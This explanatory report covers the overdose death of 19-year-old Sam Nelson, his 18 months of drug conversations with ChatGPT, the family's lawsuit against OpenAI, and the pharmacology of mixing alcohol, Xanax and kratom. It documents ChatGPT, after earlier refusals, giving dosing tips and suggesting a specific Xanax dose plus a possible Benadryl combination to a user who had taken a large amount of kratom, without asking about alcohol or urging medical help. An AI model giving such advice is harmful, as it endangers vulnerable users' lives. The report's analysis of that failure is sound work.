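# The overdose death of Sam Nelson and the drug advice ChatGPT gave him

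## The death of Sam Nelson and the record of his chats

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose in his bedroom in San Jose, California, on 31 May 2025. He had taken alcohol, Xanax (a brand of alprazolam, a benzodiazepine used to treat anxiety) and kratom (a plant product, sold in many US shops, whose main compounds act partly like opioids). For about 18 months he had been asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about drugs. It declined to answer at first but later advised him on doses, and in the last hours of his life it suggested Xanax for the nausea that kratom was causing him.

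His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, found the conversations after his death and gave them to SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, which published the story in January 2026. In May 2026 she and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Other families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and delusions. Matthew Bergman, one of the couple's lawyers, said in an interview for the Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) that this case was different because the harm came from false medical information.

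### Nelson and ChatGPT

Nelson majored in psychology, minored in writing and had a cat named Simba. In *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose*, an article for the psychedelics magazine DoubleBlind, Virdi adds that Nelson earned good grades, and quotes his mother's description of "an easy-going kid" with many friends and a love of video games. He comes across as less settled in the chats. He was anxious and depressed, and he talked to ChatGPT about mathematics, religion and his arguments with a friend as well as drugs.

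Nelson's parents knew that he used ChatGPT and saw no reason to worry. They thought it was an advanced search engine, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that published a detailed account of the family's legal complaint. Turner-Scott called it a "glorified search engine" in an interview carried by 3 News Now's *Family alleges ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice before fatal overdose*. Nelson trusted it more than they did, and once told her that it could draw on "everything on the internet" and so "had to be right".

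That is a natural misunderstanding of how a chatbot works. A search engine points to pages that people wrote, while ChatGPT generates replies using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text will continue. The model uses the conversation so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Some chatbots can also search the web, but nothing in this basic process checks a dose against a medical reference. The choice of each word is partly random, as PBS noted in its report on a study of ChatGPT's advice to teenagers, so the same question can get different answers. The answer also depends on everything the user has typed earlier in the conversation.

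A refusal is a reply in which a chatbot declines to give the information a user wants. Developers produce refusals mostly by further training, in which they show the model examples of requests it should turn down and reward it for turning them down. The model generates a refusal word by word, like any other reply. It can still give the information, because the training has only made it likely to decline certain requests in certain wordings. A different wording, or a different conversation leading up to the request, can change how likely the model is to refuse. A developer can also build controls outside the model that automatically block a reply or end a conversation, and the Scotts want a court to order OpenAI to do so.

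OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT while Nelson was using it, and much of the family's case depends on that change. The refusals of 2023 and early 2024 came from an earlier model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, ran ChatGPT during most of the disputed conversations.

### From the first question to the lawsuit

On Sunday, 19 November 2023, Nelson, then 18, asked ChatGPT, "How many grams of kratom gets you a strong high?" He said he could find little about it online and did not want to take too much by accident. ChatGPT answered, "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information or guidance on using substances," and told him to see a healthcare professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he typed, and closed the tab.

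The safeguard worked as OpenAI had designed it to. But Nelson, who was 18 and had just said he was afraid of overdosing, learned nothing new from the reply. His parents did not know he had asked.

ChatGPT was still refusing drug questions in April 2024. By Nelson's last year of college, it was giving him doses for his body weight and tips on getting the effects he wanted, according to *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star. In May 2025, home for the summer, he told his mother that he had become addicted to drugs and alcohol. She took him to a clinic, where staff laid out a treatment plan. He died the next day, according to WHMI, a Michigan radio station that carried Fox News's version of the story. Turner-Scott found him in bed that afternoon, unresponsive and with blue lips, and emergency responders could not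 revive him.

She blamed the drugs. About three weeks later, she found the conversations. "This robot is becoming his drug buddy," she remembered thinking. "I'm reading this, and I'm like, is this real?" She went to SFGATE hoping to warn other people against relying on chatbots for medical information and to show OpenAI that its safeguards were failing. She did not want to sue. She is a lawyer, and she said that in many lawsuits only the lawyers win. Early in 2026 she was still saying that she didn't have the energy for a lawsuit. Meetali Jain, who runs the nonprofit Tech Justice Law, wrote to her soon after the story appeared. Jain argued that a lawsuit might make OpenAI change course, since publicity had not. Jain also pointed out that the company had just announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records.

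| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Nelson starts using ChatGPT for homework and general questions | Complaint, with a first screenshot from 25 April, as PPC Land describes it |
| 19 November 2023 | ChatGPT refuses his question about kratom | Chat log, quoted by Virdi |
| 9 April 2024 | ChatGPT again refuses to discuss recreational drugs | Screenshot in the complaint |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | Public record |
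| 30 May 2025 | Turner-Scott takes him to a clinic | Her account to SFGATE, relayed by WHMI |
| 31 May 2025 | Nelson dies in San Jose | All accounts |
| About three weeks later | Turner-Scott discovers the drug conversations | Her account |
| 5 January 2026 | SFGATE publishes the story | AI Incident Database |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | OpenAI's announcement |
| 12 May 2026 | The Scotts sue in San Francisco County Superior Court | Court filing |

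### The evidence and its gaps

Nearly everything the public knows about the chats comes from SFGATE, either directly or through outlets that quoted it. SFGATE's reporters went through 18 months of conversations and quoted a small part of them. WTAM's *Teen Died Of Overdose After Using AI Chatbot As His 'Drug Buddy'* (2026), published the day after SFGATE's article, is typical of the other coverage and reports nothing its writers had seen for themselves. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, also relies on press reports. Because they share a source, a dozen articles from that month provide about as much evidence as one.

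The chats also reach the public through the complaint, which runs to 57 pages and reproduces screenshots, chosen by the family's lawyers, from April 2023 up to the morning of the death. A complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiffs don't have to prove it before filing. The screenshots deserve more trust than the argument around them because they preserve ChatGPT's own wording, which can differ greatly from how the family's side describes it. In *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the Tech Justice Law press release that accompanied the suit, Bergman states that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning" that the mix could kill. But PPC Land reports that the complaint quotes ChatGPT, earlier in the same conversation, Nelson's last, describing one such mixture as "how people stop breathing".

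The complaint includes graphs of Nelson's use, which rose from a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month, or more than 45 a day, before he died. The published passages are a tiny sample of these messages, chosen by people reporting a story or pursuing a lawsuit. They are good evidence that ChatGPT wrote particular things on particular dates, but poor evidence of how often it did so, how many of the 1,400 monthly messages concerned drugs, or how often it warned him or urged him to get help in unquoted conversations.

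Press accounts of the toxicology report describe alcohol, Xanax and kratom as a fatal combination and give a blood alcohol level. The report itself is not public, and neither are the full chat logs. OpenAI has not published its records, which might show exactly which version of GPT-4o wrote each reply and under what instructions.

There is no serious doubt that the conversations took place. When the family sued, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri wrote that "these interactions took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT", which suggests the company did not think the logs were forged. The dispute is over how to interpret the exchanges and who is responsible for them.

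### Where the accounts conflict

Reporters have placed Nelson in three different years of college. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* calls him a junior (third-year student), which no other account supports. Virdi and The Star describe him as finishing or in his sophomore (second) year. In PPC Land's account of the complaint, he had just finished his freshman (first) year, and Deseret News (2026) also calls him a freshman. His parents' interview in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* is consistent with the complaint, describing him as a "rising college sophomore", someone about to begin a second year.

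The disagreement is over whether he started at Merced in the autumn of 2023 or of 2024. He was 18 in November 2023 and 19 in May 2025, so he could have finished high school in either year. But SFGATE's article opens with him "on the verge of college" when he asked about kratom in November 2023, which fits only the later start. The family's version is probably right. If so, the first refusal came before he left for university, and the New York Times is a year early in tying his first drug questions to his freshman year.

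Nelson first used ChatGPT before he began college in 2023. The Daily Journal's account of the complaint says he started after he began college, but a screenshot from April of that year rules this out, and other accounts of the complaint say he was in high school.

Sources give three dates for the start of Nelson's drug questions. Virdi gives November 2023 and quotes the exchange. The complaint gives January 2024. Both can be right, because the November question was about kratom alone, while the complaint describes when he began asking how to combine substances safely. The "18 months" in most accounts also matches a November start almost to the week. WHMI dates a chat about smoking cannabis on a high dose of Xanax to February 2023, which is almost certainly an error for February 2025. The earlier date would put a detailed drug conversation before the earliest screenshot and nine months before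 the first known refusal, and the same story describes events of May 2025 as happening "months later".

According to WHMI, that May Nelson told his mother that his exchanges with the chatbot had led to his addiction. This account also needs care, because Turner-Scott told CBS News that she did not know about the drug chats before he died. More likely, he confessed only to the addiction, and someone retelling the story added the cause.

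Reports differ on where the parents live. Headlines in January 2026 called Turner-Scott a California mother, but CBS News, which interviewed the couple in May, called them Texans. Nelson died at home in San Jose, so the family had a home in California in 2025. A later move would explain the difference, though none of these reports mentions one. Angus Scott, whom many articles call Nelson's father, is his stepfather.

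### Turner-Scott's charge and OpenAI's first answer

Turner-Scott accepts that taking the drugs was her son's choice, but says ChatGPT led him to believe he was choosing safely. "He truly thought he had everything under control," she said in remarks that Deseret News printed. She said he believed that his research was keeping him safe, "and he was so wrong". In a statement that her lawyers released, she said, "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today." She also holds OpenAI responsible for removing a protection. She told CBS News that a chatbot can stop a conversation when its makers program it to, "and they took away the programming that did that".

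The logs support part of this, because ChatGPT refused such questions at first and later did not. But the logs alone are not enough to determine whether OpenAI "took away" something or a differently trained model behaved differently. In her statement she also complains that ChatGPT "did not actively encourage him to seek help". That is too broad for the whole 18 months, since the reply of November 2023 referred him to a healthcare professional, but it may well be true of the last night.

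In January 2026, OpenAI spokeswoman Kayla Wood called the death "a heartbreaking situation" in an emailed statement and said the company's thoughts were with the family. Virdi reports that OpenAI otherwise declined to answer reporters' questions on the record. Press accounts from that month add that OpenAI's rules barred ChatGPT from giving detailed guidance on illicit drug use, and that the company was strengthening its safeguards. Taken at face value, the first point is a significant concession, because it means the published replies broke OpenAI's own rules. The company did not explain how that had happened. In May, it would say in its defence that Nelson's version of ChatGPT was no longer available, but it could not yet say so in January, because GPT-4o remained in service for more than five weeks after SFGATE published its story.

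## How alcohol, Xanax and kratom together stop breathing

Nelson's toxicology report came back a couple of weeks after he died. According to SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), it showed a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which likely depressed his central nervous system until he asphyxiated. A depressant is a drug that slows the central nervous system, including the brain's control of breathing. All three substances can act as depressants, but they don't all work in the same way, which is much of why mixing them is so dangerous.

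### How the brain controls breathing

People keep breathing in their sleep because groups of nerve cells in the brainstem, at the base of the brain, fire in a steady rhythm and make the diaphragm and chest muscles contract. Other cells adjust the rhythm by sensing carbon dioxide, which the body constantly produces and breathes out. If breathing slows, carbon dioxide builds up and makes the blood more acidic, and the brainstem responds by driving the muscles harder. Halving the fresh air that reaches the lungs roughly doubles the carbon dioxide in the blood, so the signal is strong. A healthy sleeper corrects the problem within a few breaths or wakes up.

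Alcohol and Xanax weaken this system through GABA, the main chemical that nerve cells use to quiet one another. When GABA attaches to its receptor, a channel in the receptor opens and lets chloride ions into the cell, which makes the cell less likely to fire. Alprazolam, the benzodiazepine in Xanax, attaches to another part of the same receptor and makes the channel open more often when GABA is present. It does little without GABA, which limits its effect and helps explain why benzodiazepines seldom kill people who take nothing else. Alcohol also strengthens GABA's effect, and it blocks some of the receptors for glutamate, the brain's main stimulating transmitter. Enough alcohol can stop a person's breathing without any other drug.

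Kratom's main compound, mitragynine, attaches to the mu-opioid receptor, the target of morphine and fentanyl. Brainstem cells that set the breathing rhythm have this receptor. When an opioid activates it, the cells fire less and respond less to carbon dioxide. Mitragynine activates the receptor only partially, but the liver turns some of it into 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), which binds to the receptor about 46 times as strongly, according to *Is kratom contributing to deaths in polypharmacy cases?* (Matischak and Burgoon, 2026), a review of research on kratom taken with other drugs.

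It is uncertain how much plain kratom leaf slows breathing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026), the US National Institute on Drug Abuse holds that studies have not found kratom leaf or mitragynine to cause the slow, shallow breathing of a life-threatening opioid overdose. The institute holds that 7-OH does cause it. Leaf contains very little 7-OH, but since about 2023 US shops have sold gummies, tablets and tinctures of concentrated 7-OH, which manufacturers make from mitragynine. Matischak and Burgoon describe a 29-year-old who took concentrated 7-OH while drunk and went into cardiopulmonary arrest. The patient recovered after ten minutes of CPR and two doses of naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. The recovery is good evidence that the opioid effect had stopped the patient's breathing.

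### Why the mixture is worse than its parts

When one depressant slows a person's breathing, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and the brainstem can partly compensate by increasing the drive to breathe. A second drug that acts on a different target can remove this defence. An opioid dulls the response to carbon dioxide, while alcohol and alprazolam make it harder to wake up and relax the muscles that hold the throat open. Amounts that someone might survive separately can therefore kill when combined. As oxygen falls, the brain and heart begin to fail, and eventually the heart stops. Experience with the drugs gives little protection, because tolerance to the pleasant effects of opioids tends to grow faster than tolerance to their effect on breathing.

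Since 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required both benzodiazepines and opioid medicines to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, that taking the two together can cause profound sedation, slowed breathing, coma and death. Kratom is not an approved medicine, so its sellers don't have to print that warning. Matischak and Burgoon point out that a label need not even disclose that the product acts like an opioid. The pharmacology suggests that the same caution should apply to kratom. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of another depressant, such as Xanax, to someone using kratom.

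### Whether kratom slows the breakdown of Xanax

Kratom might also raise the amount of Xanax (alprazolam) in the blood. The body breaks down alprazolam mainly with an enzyme called CYP3A4, found in the liver and gut. Blocking this enzyme leaves more alprazolam in the body for longer, so doctors should not prescribe Xanax with certain antifungal drugs that strongly block CYP3A4.

In the laboratory, mitragynine blocks this enzyme too. *Translating Kratom-Drug Interactions* describes experiments on enzyme preparations from human liver and intestine. After half an hour of contact with the active enzyme, mitragynine produced the same inhibition at about a seventh of the original concentration. This usually means the enzyme has converted the compound into something that binds to it permanently, so the body has to make new enzyme. In someone who takes kratom every day, the effect could build up.

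The evidence in people is much weaker. Matischak and Burgoon list alprazolam among the drugs at risk, but the human cases they describe involve other medicines. They also write that no controlled human study has tested the interaction, which is slightly too strong, because *Clinical Assessment of the Drug Interaction Potential of the Psychotropic Natural Product* describes a trial in which 12 healthy adults took midazolam, another benzodiazepine that CYP3A enzymes break down, once alone and once after a low dose of kratom tea. But one low dose is a poor test of an effect that may build up over weeks, and the trial did not test alprazolam. The interaction is plausible, but nobody knows how large it is in a regular kratom user who takes Xanax.

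The effect would also depend on the product. Concentrated 7-OH may contain little or no mitragynine, so it would probably block CYP3A4 less than kratom leaf does and act more strongly on the opioid receptors. CYP3A4 also turns mitragynine into 7-OH, so blocking it should reduce the amount of 7-OH the body makes even as it raises the level of alprazolam.

### Why an overdose can look like sleep

The most important warning sign is that a person does not wake when someone shouts or shakes them. Other main signs are slow, shallow or irregular breathing, long pauses between breaths, gurgling or heavy snoring, and blue or grey lips and fingertips. Opioids also shrink the pupils to pinpoints, though other drugs can mask this. Anyone who sees these signs should call emergency services at once and give naloxone if they have it. Naloxone does not reverse alcohol or alprazolam, but reversing the opioid's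 part of the effect may be enough to restart breathing.

Two weeks before his death, Nelson had blurred vision after mixing kratom and Xanax. Smolin told SFGATE that this could have been a sign that his nervous system was beginning to shut down.

Most of the later signs are easy to miss in someone who has gone to bed. Snoring can be mistaken for deep sleep, and a dark room hides the colour of a person's lips. The drugs remove the discomfort that would normally wake the sleeper. The danger can also grow after the person lies down, because the gut is still absorbing what they swallowed. When Turner-Scott went to her son's room at about 1:45 in the afternoon, she assumed he was sleeping in after a late night of video games.

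### How many deaths involve kratom

Kratom appears in a small share of US overdose deaths. Those deaths totaled about 69,973 in 2025, according to the CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). No national count of kratom deaths is reliable, because routine toxicology screens do not include its compounds. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2026) reported from state data that kratom was involved in less than 1% of Ohio's accidental overdose deaths from 2019 to 2024, though the number involving kratom rose by 180%.

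The best recent national figures come from poison centers. *Increases in Kratom-Related Reports to Poison Centers* (Towers, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) counted 258 reports of exposure to kratom in 2015 and 3,434 in 2025. Over the 11 years, the centers recorded 233 deaths associated with kratom, of which 184 (79%) involved other substances. Opioids were present in 62% of the deaths, benzodiazepines in 20% and alcohol in 19%. These figures include only deaths reported to a poison center, so a person found dead at home may never be counted.

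Death investigations show even more mixing. Olsen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Unintentional Drug Overdose Deaths with Kratom Detected*, studied overdose deaths in 27 states in 2016 and 2017. According to Matischak and Burgoon's review, about 95% of the 152 people with kratom in their systems had taken something else too. The review seems to have copied the wrong number for another set of 35 deaths. It gives 91.4% as the share of mixed-drug cases, but *The acute adverse health effects of kratom*, which covers 35 deaths, gives 91.4% as the share who were male and lists 15 as mixed-drug poisonings.

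The American Kratom Association, which represents the industry, objected to the coverage of the poison center figures. In *Sensationalized Headlines Misrepresent CDC Kratom Report*, its spokesman Haddow argued that such data cannot show that kratom caused a death and that most of the deaths involved several drugs. Both points are correct, but the second is little reassurance for someone in Nelson's position, since most people who use kratom also use other substances.

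### The law on kratom and 7-OH

When Nelson died, neither kratom nor 7-OH was a controlled substance under federal law. The FDA considered both unlawful in foods and supplements, but shops sold them openly. In June 2025, the month after his death, the FDA sent warning letters to seven companies selling 7-OH, and in July the health department recommended controls on some 7-OH products, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date for Above-Threshold 7-OH* (2026). That December, federal agents seized thousands of units from warehouses around Kansas City, according to a letter from Senator Marshall (2026) urging the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to act.

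In July 2026, the DEA announced plans to place concentrated 7-OH and three related opioids temporarily in Schedule I, the most restrictive class of controlled drugs, which also includes heroin. It added the three related opioids first, on 26 August. DEA's *Temporary Placement of Mitragynine Pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15, and MGM-16 in Schedule I* (2026) cited the risk of life-threatening respiratory depression and described flavoured chewable tablets in bright packaging. An order on 7-OH followed on 4 December, to take effect on 9 December and last two years. It applies above a set concentration, and to products with less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH and a related compound. The government cited 169 reports of harm since 2023, including 21 deaths, though EconoTimes notes that these do not show that 7-OH alone was to blame in every case. Associated Press' *Trump officials issue a ban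 on synthetic kratom* (2026) reported that the ban does not cover products made from the kratom plant itself.

Some states have gone further. On 1 July 2026 Kansas put both kratom and 7-OH in Schedule I, according to Weakley (2026), in *DEA files intent to temporarily move 7-OH, 3 related substances*. Ohio's governor banned synthetic kratom by executive order, and in January 2026 the state's pharmacy board recommended banning every form. New York chose sales limits instead, including a cap per serving. The limits take effect on 21 February 2027, according to *DEA sets temporary Schedule I controls for concentrated 7-OH products* (2026). Bans may not keep kratom away from people who want it. Three years after San Diego banned it, 46% of the city's retailers were still selling it, according to research that Matischak and Burgoon cite.

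### What Nelson's toxicology leaves open

Nelson's blood alcohol level was 0.125%, about one and a half times the limit for driving in most US states. He would have been clearly drunk, but people who die of alcohol alone usually have levels above 0.3%. Alprazolam (Xanax) rarely kills by itself. Matischak and Burgoon found only one published death in which laboratory tests confirmed that kratom was the only drug, and that person also had heart and liver disease. The combination therefore explains Nelson's death much better than any one of the three drugs does.

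Exactly how he died is less certain. SFGATE's account and the family's complaint, as PPC Land describes it, both say the drugs "likely" caused the depression that led to asphyxiation. The Daily Journal's summary of the lawsuit omits "likely". Asphyxiation means the body was starved of oxygen, which can happen because the drive to breathe fails, the throat closes or the person inhales vomit. Nelson had been nauseous that night, but the published accounts do not say which of these happened. The alcohol reading also cannot show whether he drank before or after he asked ChatGPT about taking Xanax.

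No published account gives the level of alprazolam in his blood or the amount of Xanax he took. This is the most important gap because the blood level might show whether he took roughly the amount ChatGPT had suggested or far more, although an interaction with kratom could also have raised it. A kratom level would be less useful. Matischak and Burgoon report a median mitragynine level of 120 nanograms per millilitre in people who had died and 62 in people who had survived, but the two groups overlapped so much that the level alone cannot identify a fatal exposure.

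It is also unclear whether he took leaf kratom or concentrated 7-OH. He began his last conversation by asking about "7-OH Consumption and Dosing", but he may not have taken it. Finding 7-OH in his blood would not prove that he took the concentrate, since the liver also makes 7-OH from leaf kratom. In tests by the DEA, 39 of 42 blood samples that contained 7-OH also contained mitragynine. The ratio of mitragynine to 7-OH would be more informative. In one set of 51 deaths, blood from the leg contained on average about 31 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH, so a far lower ratio would suggest a concentrated product. But 7-OH is stable in refrigerated blood for only about a week. Unless the laboratory tested Nelson's sample quickly, it could have missed some of the 7-OH that was there when he died.

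## The last conversation, message by message

On Friday, 30 May 2025, a clinic gave Sam Nelson a number to call for a psychiatrist's appointment. That evening his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, took him to Panda Express, his favourite restaurant. He stayed up late playing video games, and around midnight he was asking ChatGPT about drugs.

Most of what is known about that conversation comes from SFGATE, which quotes the log directly, and PPC Land, which describes the screenshots in the family's complaint. Neither prints the whole exchange, and each includes passages the other lacks.

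### From 7-OH to Xanax

According to SFGATE, Nelson began by asking about "7-OH Consumption and Dosing". The capitals make this look more like a title ChatGPT automatically gave the conversation than something a teenager typed, so his first message may not have been published.

A few minutes before 12:21 a.m., he told ChatGPT that he had taken 15 grams of kratom, according to SFGATE. PPC Land gives the amount as 15 milligrams, but SFGATE's figure is almost certainly right. Fifteen milligrams of kratom powder is barely a pinch, yet PPC Land reports that ChatGPT called the amount excessive and noted his high tolerance. PPC Land also describes a plan for cutting down on kratom, which ChatGPT had given him four weeks earlier, that gave doses in grams. Milligrams would make sense if he had been reporting a dose of 7-OH, but both outlets reported kratom.

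Earlier in the same conversation, according to the complaint, ChatGPT told Nelson that mixing sedatives and benzodiazepines to reach a nodding state is "how people stop breathing". Nodding is slang for drifting in and out of consciousness on an opioid. PPC Land does not give the message that prompted this reply. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say ChatGPT also encouraged him that night to go to a dark, quiet room and advised him to take Benadryl or Xanax with a high dose of kratom. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT suggested adding Benadryl to get the effect he wanted.

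SFGATE mentions neither the nodding nor the dark room. These fragments may come from the part of the chat before he felt ill, about how to make the high stronger. If so, the complaint contains an exchange at least as damaging as the one SFGATE published, in which ChatGPT named the danger and discussed the drugs that cause it. But this is a guess from a few quoted words, and the full screenshots might show something else.

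By 12:21 Nelson was asking about nausea. "Can xanax alleviate kratom induced nausea in small amounts?" he typed.

ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous, and told him to take Xanax only if "you haven't taken other depressants like alcohol". It also told him that Xanax could calm his body and "smooth out the tail end of the high". Under the words "Your Best Move Right Now", it advised him to sip cold lemon water, lie propped up and take 0.25 to 0.5 mg of Xanax, but "only if symptoms feel intense or you're anxious". If he was still nauseous after an hour, it said, it could "troubleshoot further (Benadryl combo, timing, food intake, etc.)". It ended by asking what his symptoms were and how intense the nausea was.

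No published account quotes a reply from Nelson to the Benadryl offer. PPC Land calls the offer ChatGPT's "final relevant response", which leaves open whether he typed anything afterwards. His mother went to his room nearly thirteen and a half hours after he asked about Xanax.

### Blurred vision and hiccups

According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Nelson's symptoms got worse that night, with blurred vision and hiccups, and ChatGPT did not tell him to get medical help. The lawyers make a stronger claim in their press release, that ChatGPT missed "the physical indicators that Sam was dying".

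The blurred vision probably happened on another night. SFGATE places it in a long chat that began on 17 May, two weeks earlier, when Nelson appeared to have mixed kratom with Xanax and asked whether the mixture could blur his vision. He could have had the same symptom again on 31 May, since he was taking the same drugs. But SFGATE's reporter had the log and thought the symptom serious enough to ask a toxicologist about it, so the article would probably have mentioned it if it had also occurred on the night he died. If so, either PPC Land confused the two dates while summarising the 57-page complaint, or the error was already in the complaint.

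No other account gives a date for the hiccups, so nausea is the only symptom that both accounts place on the last night. PPC Land notes that hiccups can indicate shallow breathing, but they are a weak sign of it because people often get them from drinking or a full stomach. This makes the claim about "physical indicators" harder to support. ChatGPT still had good reason to send him for help, because he had reported a large dose of an opioid-like drug, felt sick, and was thinking of taking a sedative.

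SFGATE reports that in the 17 May chat, ChatGPT told Nelson that Xanax could help with nausea from kratom. He may have asked his question at 12:21 to check something ChatGPT had already told him.

### What the reply got right and wrong

Parts of the reply were sound. Xanax and kratom are dangerous together, and alcohol makes the mixture more dangerous. Lying propped up is common advice for nausea, although when someone might pass out, first-aiders lay them on their side so that vomit can drain from the mouth. Even using Xanax for nausea has some basis in medicine. Doctors sometimes prescribe benzodiazepines to chemotherapy patients who feel sick before a treatment, but they can check what else the patient is taking.

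The suggested amount matches the usual starting dose for anxiety, and by itself it would be very unlikely to kill a healthy adult. The advice was dangerous because Nelson already had kratom, and probably alcohol, in his body. The press release's phrase "lethal dosage recommendation" wrongly attributes the danger to the dose itself.

The condition about alcohol did not address the kratom. ChatGPT told him to avoid Xanax if he had taken "other depressants", but kratom is a depressant in large amounts, and he had just said he had taken a lot of it. Someone who had drunk no alcohol that night could have believed he met the condition and added a benzodiazepine to an opioid-like drug.

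The instruction to wait until symptoms felt "intense" before taking a sedative was also backwards, because feeling worse after that much kratom is a reason to call a poison centre or wake someone up. Following it would have meant taking the sedative when Nelson most needed somebody to watch him. ChatGPT's advice also allowed the sedative if he was anxious, and his chats show that he often was.

The phrase "tail end of the high" implied that the kratom was wearing off. Nelson had told ChatGPT how much he had taken, but no published message shows when he took it. If he had taken it recently, its effects could still have been building. Nelson had asked only about nausea, but the phrase also gave him a second reason to take Xanax, that it would make the high more pleasant.

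Benadryl (diphenhydramine) is an antihistamine that can relieve some kinds of nausea and makes people drowsy. Its packaging warns that alcohol, sedatives and tranquillisers may increase the drowsiness. Xanax usually peaks in the blood one to two hours after a person swallows it, so ChatGPT was offering to discuss another sedating drug at about the time the Xanax would be strongest.

In the published passages, ChatGPT never asked Nelson whether he had been drinking. It made not drinking a condition for taking the Xanax but left him to check that himself, then asked about his nausea, which would help it treat the symptom. If he had said he had been drinking, ChatGPT's own condition would have ruled out the Xanax. It also does not seem to have asked whether he had taken leaf or an extract, whether he had already taken any Xanax that day, or whether he was alone. His mother and stepfather were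 probably asleep in the same house.

### Why the warning could read as permission

A warning that two drugs are dangerous together normally means that a person should not take them together. But when a dose follows the warning, the reader may assume that whoever chose it made it small enough to avoid the danger. The reply gave Nelson a small dose after he had asked about "small amounts".

The layout had the same effect. The warning was general, while the dose was exact and appeared under a heading about the best thing to do at that moment. Someone who felt ill after midnight and wanted relief would probably go straight to that part. Suggesting lemon water beside it made the Xanax look like another home remedy.

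There is a reasonable but limited defence of the reply. It described the combination as dangerous, named alcohol as a reason not to take Xanax, and reserved the drug for intense symptoms or anxiety. An adult who had been drinking and read it carefully should have left the Xanax alone. But this defence depends on Nelson applying the condition about alcohol correctly, and people who have been drinking are bad at that kind of judgement. It also doesn't address the missing point about kratom, which even a sober and careful reader could not have worked out from the reply.

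### What Craig Smolin would have done

Smolin, the toxicologist, told SFGATE that he would never recommend adding another depressant to kratom. His objection applies to any amount, so ChatGPT could not have resolved it by suggesting a smaller amount or giving a longer warning.

He also told SFGATE that AI does not ask the follow-up questions it needs to give medical advice safely, and that it "can't pick up on verbal cues or body language either". The point about questions is more relevant to this case. A clinician in the room might have noticed slurred speech or the smell of alcohol, but ChatGPT could have simply asked Nelson whether he had been drinking.

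Smolin is one expert responding to a reporter, and he never examined Nelson, but his view is hardly controversial given the official warnings against combining benzodiazepines with opioid medicines. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, called the final replies "insane" and asked, "Who on earth gives that advice?" Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, a harm reduction educator, told Virdi that it is "a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give people dosing advice".

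### How others have summarised the exchange

CBS News reported that, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT advised Nelson that it was safe to take kratom with Xanax. ChatGPT did not write this in the published part of the last conversation, and at 12:21 it wrote the opposite. A reader could fairly conclude that ChatGPT treated the combination as safe enough in a small dose, but that is a judgement about the effect of its advice, and a news report should not present it as what ChatGPT wrote.

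ChatGPT did warn about mixing benzodiazepines with sedatives or opioids, according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death*, which also draws on the complaint. The claim that it gave no warning is therefore also wrong. A caption in ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* describes the combination as "allegedly prescribed by ChatGPT without warning of risk", and the family's lawyer Matthew Bergman has made a similar claim.

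The complaint makes a narrower and stronger claim, quoted by Engadget, that ChatGPT "did not tell Sam that this recommended combination would likely kill him". Dupré's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* similarly reports that ChatGPT noted the mixture could be risky but, according to the complaint, never that it could be deadly. The earlier line about how people stop breathing weakens this claim, because it plainly describes death. However, PPC Land reports that the line was about sedatives and benzodiazepines, and does not say whether ChatGPT mentioned kratom there. ChatGPT does not tell Nelson in any published message that the kratom he had taken and the Xanax he was considering could kill him.

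The family's side also calls the dose "unprompted". That is fair as to the amount, since Nelson had not asked how much to take, but misleading about the drug, because he had asked about Xanax himself, even if the idea had come from ChatGPT two weeks before.

OpenAI told Scripps News, in a statement carried by 3 News Now, that ChatGPT had at first refused and gave the information only after additional prompts. That wording closely matches the refusal of November 2023, a year and a half before Nelson died. Nothing published from his last night shows ChatGPT refusing him anything, though the statement could lead a reader to think he had argued his way past a refusal that night.

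ChatGPT told Nelson not to take Xanax if he had already been drinking. SFGATE, which printed the most careful account of the log, added that "Sam did not follow ChatGPT's advice", citing his blood alcohol level of 0.125%. Virdi reads the toxicology report the same way. SFGATE's line is misleading because it suggests that ChatGPT told him not to drink and he drank anyway.

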